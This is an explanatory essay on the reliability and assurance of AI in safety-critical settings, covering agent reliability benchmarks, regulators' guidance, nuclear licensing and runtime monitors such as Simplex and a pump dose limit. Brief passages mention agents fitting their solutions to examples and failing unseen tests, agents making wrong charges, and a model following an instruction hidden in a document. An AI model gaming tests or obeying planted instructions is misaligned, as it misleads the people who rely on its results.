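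The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each attempted two sets of tasks. In the first, τ-bench, an agent handles bookings and refunds for a simulated airline. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks, because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24. The second, GAIA, has 165 questions that require browsing the web and working with files. The agents did each task five times, at temperature zero where the model supported that setting.

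The table gives one measure from each dimension, with scores from Princeton's tracker averaged over both sets of tasks. Higher is better, and 1 is perfect.

| Dimension | Example of a measure | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result each time? | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Robustness | How much of its accuracy remains when someone rephrases the task? | 0.76 | 0.96 |
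| Predictability | Is it more confident on tasks it solved than on tasks it failed? (0.5 is chance) | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Safety | In what share of tasks does it break no rules? | 0.67 | 0.99 |

If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

> (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in all five attempts at a task scores 1. Four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. The best average was 0.87, which means that between about 14% and 20% of tasks had mixed results, depending on how the attempts split. The first version of the study used a formula that gave 0 to every task with a mixed result, and several readers pointed out the mistake.

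An agent that fails a task five times out of five also scores 1 for consistency. The least accurate agent solved 16.7% of its tasks but was more consistent than ten of the other fourteen. Rabanser and colleagues designed the measure this way because people can plan around a task that always fails much more easily than one that fails a third of the time.

The paper's main conclusion is that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. Accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80%, while the overall reliability score, which averages every dimension except safety, ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. This comparison is weaker than it looks because a poor agent can get a high reliability score by failing consistently, which leaves the score less room to rise.

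Some individual measures are more worrying. The most accurate agent scored 0.54 for predictability, as defined in the table, so its stated confidence was little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Someone who wanted to check only the doubtful answers would not know which to check. Most agents handled technical faults well, such as a tool that stopped responding, but rephrasing the instructions could noticeably reduce their accuracy.

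The overall safety score multiplies the chance of breaking a rule by the average severity and subtracts the result from 1. One agent broke a rule in about 6% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.53:

> 1 − 0.06 × 0.53 ≈ 0.97

This agent broke a rule in one task out of 17 and still scored 0.97 for safety. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall average so that good scores on other measures cannot hide a rare disaster, but a high safety score can hide one too. The safety score also depends on another language model, which read the records and rated the violations.

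The final version added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all clearly more accurate than earlier models. Reliability rose slightly on the airline tasks, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Consistency also varied considerably by task. GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 for overall consistency on one set and 0.84 on the other, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model.

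None of these scores is a probability of failure in the engineering sense. Calculating that probability requires a definition of failure, an operational profile and a set of operating conditions, and Rabanser and colleagues say all three are still undefined for agents. An agent can reach the right result in an unsafe way, for example by changing a booking correctly without checking the caller's identity.

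### Safety decisions in industrial control

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance for operators of power stations, waterworks and factories. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), led by the American agency CISA, advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

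The main reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone and that a model can invent a plausible but false answer. An operator who believes it may run equipment in an unsafe condition. The agencies add that people often cannot tell why a model made a decision, which makes errors hard to diagnose. Models can become less accurate as a plant changes, and they may respond too slowly for a control system. Operators who rely on them may forget how to run the plant by hand.

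The voluntary guidance allows for some AI in control systems, such as small predictive models that run on local controllers to spot unusual readings. It expects language models mostly in business offices, where they might work on data exported from the plant. The agencies want a person involved in important decisions and a way to return to ordinary automation when the AI performs badly.

CISA gives no failure rates to support the advice. An engineer could easily run a language model through 3,000 simulated emergencies, and if it never failed, the zero-failure rule would support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 demands. But when engineers can define the emergencies this precisely, they can usually specify the right response too, and a short program will then do the job faster. A language model would be more useful when an operator describes an unusual problem in their own words, but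 nobody knows what a representative sample of such problems looks like. The agencies' advice is therefore sound even without failure rates.

### Documents for nuclear licences

Language models can affect a nuclear plant's safety without controlling the plant. Several companies want to use them to draft licensing documents. Microsoft has promoted the idea, and the reactor maker Westinghouse has trained a model on its own data for this purpose.

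Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue in *Fission for Algorithms* that this misunderstands what the documents are for. British rules, for example, require those responsible for a nuclear site to "demonstrate effective understanding and control of the hazards". Engineers gain that understanding by analysing what could go wrong and comparing designs, and the documents record it. If a model writes the document, it may record an understanding that the engineers don't have.

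An engineer who has to explain why the control rods will drop within two seconds may discover, while looking for evidence, that nobody has measured the drop time since a change to the rods. A language model can write a fluent explanation from older documents, which hides the missing measurement.

The companies reply that experts will review the drafts. Guerra and Khlaaf doubt that this is enough, because people tend to trust a computer's output, and a subtle error in a convincing text is hard to spot. Careful checking could take longer than writing the document. They also cite a NASA review from March 2025, which found no good evidence that language models can produce sound safety arguments. The NASA researchers warned that automation would change people's role in a way that might set them up to fail.

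Guerra and Khlaaf also rely on outdated accuracy figures for older models, such as scores below 50% on a test of factual questions. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated a 2023 experiment in which 55% of the references in ChatGPT's literature reviews were fake, and found that recent models rarely invented references.

Most of the value of a hazard analysis lies in what engineers learn by producing it. This is a better argument against having a language model write the analysis than the risk of errors, and it holds even if the model is accurate. It still allows some uses of language models. For example, converting a finished table to another regulator's format teaches an engineer little about a reactor, so little is lost if a model does it.

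### Rapid gains in capability

One reply to these concerns is that models are improving so fast that any measured weakness will soon be gone. The evidence for rapid improvement is strong. Queen and Zou retested 50 published findings about language models and found that 44% had largely disappeared in newer models and another 34% had weakened. Most of those that disappeared were failures of ability, such as miscounting letters.

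Consistency can improve quickly too. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested agents on finding the causes of faults, with three attempts at each case. Agents using a weaker model solved 32% to 36% of cases on some attempts but not others, compared with 7% or 8% for agents using a stronger model. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 467 tasks requiring long series of requests to other software. Requiring success in all five attempts, instead of averaging them, lowered the leading models' scores by only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points, but lowered one small model's score by 26.3 points.

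Other recent tests are less encouraging. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent running one of Anthropic's Sonnet models solved 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 12 of them all five times. Radar Digital's *ShellBench* (2026) covers 53,100 runs with twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra. Even the best agents failed nearly four tasks in ten, and 15.7% of all attempts involved a safety failure.

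Language models also make mistakes on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions were in groups of four similar ones. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but on average they got every question right on every repeat in only 85.8% of the groups. Most of the wrong answers were on questions with pictures, where extra time to reason helped much less than it did with text.

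The improvement needed depends on the use. In *New Paper*, a summary of their study for general readers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that agents acting alone in high-stakes work need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%. The lower figure means one failure in 1,000, the same figure that assessors accepted for Sizewell B. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan expect each tenfold reduction in failures to be about as hard as the last, but say they could be wrong. If reliability kept rising in a straight line, it would reach 100% in about three years.

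Better models will probably make agents acceptable for many jobs where they are now too erratic. But each new model restarts the count of failure-free runs, so faster improvement leaves less time to collect evidence about each model.

### Narrower tasks

Developers can also give a model a narrower task. This fits Khlaaf's argument, because people can describe the envelope of a narrow task. Testing also becomes more meaningful, since testers can define failure and collect typical examples.

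*Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) tested models on reading technical datasheets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 got all 25 items right in every repeat. Qwen gave the same result across repeats on only 13 of 25, mainly because of a fault in the software that ran it. With one setting changed, it got 24 or 25 right each time.

These are good results, but 25 items are very few. Even if the items were a random sample of future work, the zero-failure rule would show only that the two leading models misread fewer than about 11% of items. A claim of one error in 1,000 would require 3,000 varied items, which someone could collect at reasonable cost.

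Giving a language model a narrow task does not restrict what it can output. A model that reads component datasheets can still write a voltage that appears nowhere in the datasheet, or follow an instruction hidden in the document. The surrounding software has to enforce the limits, for example by rejecting any value outside the component's possible range.

### Writing a program instead of acting

Sometimes the model is not needed during operation, because it can write an ordinary program that engineers then assure and install in the usual way. If a language model writes the three-signal reactor trip, eight tests show whether the program follows the rule. The model might have written a different program on another day, but this doesn't matter because the plant runs only the program that passed.

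Rabanser and colleagues mention a similar idea, which they call speculative. An agent could try different strategies during development and then follow one fixed plan once it is in use.

For larger programs, engineers can use requirements-based tests, static analysis and proofs, which AI agents can now also write. The evidence remains valid until someone changes the program, even if the model that wrote it has since been replaced.

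This would help with the airline tasks, where wrong charges and refunds were the agents' most common violation. A few facts, such as the fare and the time of cancellation, usually determine a refund, so a fixed program can calculate the amount correctly every time. The language model would only have to work out from the customer's message which booking to cancel. It could still pick the wrong booking, so the program should show the customer the details and ask for confirmation.

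People still have to check what the model writes, and passing the examples they gave it is weak evidence that the program works. Radar Digital's *AI agents fail unseen tests, AgentSWE reveals* (2026) describes a study in which models built agents for 25 tasks. Systems that scored above 90 on the examples averaged 9.9 on tests the models had not seen, partly because the models had adapted their solutions to the examples. The study concerned agents, but an ordinary program can also fit its examples too closely. The final tests therefore have to come from the requirements, and the model should not see them beforehand.

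A fixed program is also less flexible. If the airline renames a column in its database, an agent may infer the change and continue, while the program stops with an error. That is a nuisance in a refund system, but in a safety system a clear stop is often better than an improvised solution, provided that stopping is safe.

This approach works only for tasks that people can specify. No short set of rules can interpret every customer complaint or every operator's description of a strange noise, so systems that interpret them still need a language model at runtime.

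## Runtime limits on a component that cannot be analysed

Engineers had to build safe systems around unpredictable components long before language models existed. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of a patient who can press a button for more morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient, who may be confused or press the button repeatedly, but designers can keep the infusion pump safe by limiting how much morphine the button releases.

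Engineers can use a *runtime monitor* when software has no written requirements or when its behaviour depends on millions of trained weights. The monitor is a simpler component that checks the software's outputs during operation and overrides unsafe ones. Engineers then have to understand the monitor and whatever takes over when it intervenes, but not the software it checks.

### The Simplex design

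Sha introduces the idea with a program that sorts a list. A team has a fast sorting program that is too complicated to prove correct and a slow one that it has proved correct. It combines them as follows:

1. The fast program rearranges the list through a small, proven routine that can move items but cannot add, delete or change them.
2. A checker reads through the result once to see whether it is in order.
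3. If the result is in order and arrived on time, the system uses it.
4. Otherwise, the slow program sorts the list.

The final list is always correct, even if the fast program is full of bugs.

A flight computer cannot check its commands this way, because nobody can say on the spot whether a particular movement of the elevators is correct. Sha's *Simplex* architecture uses an easier check. It pairs a complex controller, which performs well but may contain faults, with a simple controller that engineers have analysed thoroughly. A switching rule allows a command from the complex controller, even a poor one, if the simple controller could still keep the system stable from the state that would result. Otherwise, the system rejects the command and the simple controller takes over. The check has to happen before the command takes effect, because the simple controller may not be able to recover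 an aircraft that is already out of control.

Sha sees the same principle in the Boeing 777. Its normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller is based on the older, simpler control laws of the 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

Simplex began as a way to update factory and defence systems without stopping them. In the usual method, several computers run copies of one program and the majority decides. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) point out in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* that if engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote the upgraded ones and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade a majority and the new version has a bug, the whole system fails. Simplex lets them try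 the new program while keeping the old one on standby.

### Partitioning memory and processor time

The monitor and the simple controller can protect the system only if the complex program cannot damage them. *Partitioning* prevents programs that share a computer from taking each other's memory or processor time.

To protect memory, the operating system's kernel keeps a table of the addresses each program may use. If a program tries to write anywhere else, the processor blocks the write and returns control to the kernel. A fault in the complex controller can therefore crash that controller but cannot change the dose limit stored in the monitor.

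The kernel can protect processor time by following a fixed timetable. For example, in every 50 milliseconds it might give the first 5 to the monitor and simple controller and the next 40 to the complex controller. A hardware timer then interrupts the complex controller, even if it is stuck in an endless loop. Sha and colleagues use a more flexible method that gives priority to the programs that run most often. Every program meets its deadline if their combined demand stays below a threshold, about 83% of the processor's time for two independent programs. This assumes that no program runs longer than its stated maximum, so the kernel still has to cut off any that does.

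Partitioning then depends on the kernel, and a proven microkernel such as seL4 is a much better basis for it than Linux. Even a proven kernel may not prevent the delays that cores sharing memory can cause each other. Bloomfield and Rushby rank the mechanisms that keep programs apart among the hardest engineering problems in computer science and advise against "homespun" solutions. Sha's team was working on putting the simple controller on a separate programmable chip, where operating-system faults cannot affect it.

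### A dose limit for an infusion pump

Suppose a neural network controls how fast a pump delivers an opioid, based on the patient's breathing. Doctors have set a limit of 10 milligrams in any hour. A small monitor counts the turns of the pump's motor to work out how much the patient has received in the past hour, and it can switch the motor off.

The monitor has to act before its count reaches 10 milligrams, because the patient may already have received more than the count shows and will receive a little more before the pump stops:

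| Reason | Largest extra amount |
|---|---|
| Error in the count | 0.2 mg |
| Delay of up to 10 seconds at the full speed of 0.02 mg per second (5 until the next check, 1 to decide, 4 for the motor to stop) | 0.2 mg |
| Pressure in the tube pushes out more drug after the motor stops | 0.1 mg |

The highest safe threshold is therefore

> 10 − 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 9.5 mg

At full speed, the count reaches 9.5 milligrams after 475 seconds, which is the latest moment to switch. The pump would reach the 10 milligram limit 25 seconds later.

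The monitor has to allow for the possibility that the network could switch to full speed immediately after a check. A higher threshold would therefore be unsafe, even though the 10-second delay would add only 0.02 milligrams at a tenth of full speed.

The threshold also depends on what happens after the switch. An opioid pump can stop, but for a drug the patient cannot do without, the fallback might be a steady 1 milligram per hour. If the pump has just run at full speed, nearly all of what it delivered will still count towards the hourly total for most of the next hour, while the fallback adds almost another milligram. The monitor then has to switch at 8.5 milligrams.

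*ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues on an aviation standard for runtime monitors, warns against switching back and forth too often. If the network regained control as soon as the count fell below 9.5 milligrams, it could lose control again seconds later. Waiting until the count falls to 7 milligrams, for example, would prevent this.

The limit holds whatever the network does, as long as the monitor's information is correct. If a nurse loads a solution ten times stronger than the concentration set on the pump, the monitor will count 9.5 milligrams when the patient has received 95.

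### The reliability of a complex channel with a simple one

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, work out how much a simple second channel improves a system's reliability. They model a reactor like Sizewell B, where either the complex protection software or a much simpler backup can shut down the core.

Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. "Perfect" means that it would never fail dangerously, however long people used it. Then

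> probability that the system fails on a demand ≤ p_A × p_B

If the complex channel fails once in 10,000 demands, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the simple one is imperfect, the result is

> 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

The system fails only if both channels fail, and the simple channel can fail only if it is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the worst-case assumption that an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does. The system's failure probability is then at most the probability that the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. Whether the simple channel is perfect does not depend on which emergency occurs, so this bound can be calculated by multiplying the probability that the complex channel fails by the probability that the simple one is imperfect. The failure probabilities of the two channels cannot be multiplied in this way, because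 both channels may fail in the same difficult emergencies.

The calculation makes several assumptions:

- Either channel can make the system safe without the other.
- The safety requirements that define a failure are correct.
- The assessor knows both probabilities.
- The channels share no sensor, mechanism or misunderstanding that could defeat both.

Assessors can never be sure of the last point, so Littlewood and Rushby add an allowance for common causes. They suggest 1 in 100,000, the limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for such claims:

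> 1/100,000 + 1/10,000,000 ≈ 1/99,000

The allowance is a hundred times larger than the product, so improving either channel would hardly change the result. Separate sensors could help more if assessors then accepted a smaller allowance.

The two probabilities also rest on different kinds of evidence. Realistic tests can support the figure for the complex channel, but the one for the simple channel is a judgement based on its design, proofs and tests. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for the simple channel, but confirming 1 in 1,000 from experience alone would take about 3,000 comparable programs, all of them perfect.

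Often nobody can justify any figure for a complex component such as a language model in an open-ended job. A cautious assessor would then set p_A to 1, so all the assurance would come from the simple channel, with a bound of 1 in 1,000 before accounting for common causes of failure.

Littlewood and Rushby use rates for a system that runs continuously. If a controller breaks a safety requirement once in 10,000 hours and its monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the combination fails at most once in 10 million hours, not counting faults in shared parts. This is still a hundred times more often than the aviation target allows. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, apply the same reasoning to missed deadlines. Their simple channel runs only the critical code on its own processor, so engineers can calculate the code's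 longest running time.

### Monitors that watch for the wrong thing

A monitor that works exactly as its designers specified can still make matters worse. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their instrument displays went blank. The aircraft was rolling faster than 40 degrees per second, which the designers had considered implausible, so a monitor treated the readings as a sign of a faulty data connection and reset it.

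Designers who try too hard to avoid false alarms can end up suppressing real warnings. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 on its way to London lost power because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A fault in the computer that controlled fuel transfer kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate monitor could detect low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that this was to prevent false alarms. They would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have given an earlier warning and probably few false alarms.

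### Systems with no safe state

A reactor can shut down, but an aircraft in flight needs a fallback that can fly it. Such a fallback requires much more software than a shutdown switch, so it is harder to argue that the software is probably perfect. Littlewood and Rushby therefore consider their two-channel design most suitable for systems that have a safe state.

Engineers can sometimes create a safe state by restricting where the system operates. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German project for cargo drones that fly over unpopulated land. If a drone leaves its permitted area, a monitor ends the flight before the drone can reach people. Airlines could not use this method, though losing a cargo drone over empty land may be acceptable.

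### Monitors that need the same perception

The drone's monitor needs only the drone's position, which ordinary navigation equipment can provide, but a monitor for a driverless car has to locate pedestrians, and recognising them usually takes a neural network.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. Its sensors had detected the victim 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification, from vehicle to "other" to bicycle, and never correctly predicted the victim's path. A monitor that relied on the same perception output would have had the same flaw. New designs still have this dependence. For example, *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a parking system whose emergency brake works only if a neural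 network detects the obstacle.

A brake triggered by radar can work without a neural network, but it reacts crudely and misses many dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which automatic emergency brakes helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections. They suggest putting a second AI system, ideally with its own perception, between the main system and the brake. If the main system misclassifies an obstacle as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, the second system could change lanes before the brake has to make an emergency stop. The assurance still comes from the brake, but passengers experience fewer sudden stops. Designers can also make the task easier, for example by giving a driverless shuttle its own track.

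### Permitted actions that combine badly

The pump's monitor totals the doses delivered over an hour, so the network cannot exceed the limit by giving many small doses. A monitor that checked each dose separately would not prevent that. But two such pumps could together give one patient 20 milligrams in an hour, and a sedative from another device could make even a permitted dose of the opioid deadly.

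Monitoring the physical result is often better than monitoring the component's actions. In the chemical plant where an agent could silence an alarm and reduce the coolant flow, an independent shutdown triggered by the vessel's temperature would work whichever actions had caused the overheating. This approach requires a measurable result, and no sensor can detect whether a message has misled a technician, so a system that can do harm through what it writes is much harder to limit.

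### Dependability and trustworthiness

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two perspectives on systems that contain AI. From the *dependability* perspective, engineers trust the AI as little as possible and rely on simpler components to keep the system safe. From the *trustworthiness* perspective, they try to assure the AI itself through careful training, testing and analysis. In the two-channel calculation, a case based purely on dependability sets p_A to 1, while one based purely on trustworthiness has no second channel.

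Most real designs fall between these extremes. In the FAA's runway-alignment study, Paul and colleagues emphasise trustworthiness through an argument about the network's data and training, but they also include filters and a comparison of three cameras. Bloomfield and Rushby favour dependability but accept that many systems need both, because those systems' monitors depend on AI to perceive the world.

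Dependability is clearly the better choice for the pump, because a short program that engineers can analyse completely can enforce the dose limit. Dependability offers much less for a car in city traffic, where a monitor simple enough to analyse cannot recognise most of the dangers.

### Aviation guidance on runtime assurance

In aviation, engineers call this approach *runtime assurance*. The standards organisation ASTM International published its F3269 standard for unmanned aircraft in 2017 and revised it in 2021. ASTM (2021) presents runtime assurance as "an alternative to design-time assurance" for complex functions that developers cannot assure in the usual way.

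According to Nagarajan and colleagues, who included FAA and Boeing staff and wrote while the revision was under way, the standard requires the monitor, switch and fallback to each meet the level of assurance that the complex function would otherwise have needed. Every condition in which the complex function will operate also needs a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the manufacturer must develop it or rule out operating in that condition.

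In return, manufacturers can use components that lack aviation records, such as car parts with a long service history. They can also update the complex function with less recertification, which matters for AI models that change every few months.

The idea also has precedents in crewed aircraft. Sha describes a flight guidance system that steers a level A autopilot but is certified only to level C. Littlewood and Rushby cite aircraft guidelines that suggested building a level A system from a level C main channel and a level A monitor.

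None of this is general approval for AI in critical roles. ASTM notes that no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with such functions when it developed the standard. In 2024, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* called existing software guidance inadequate for AI that has learned its task. The agency planned to start with lower-risk uses. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) assesses runtime assurance as one way to reduce the risk, but still recommends new standards and certification processes for AI.
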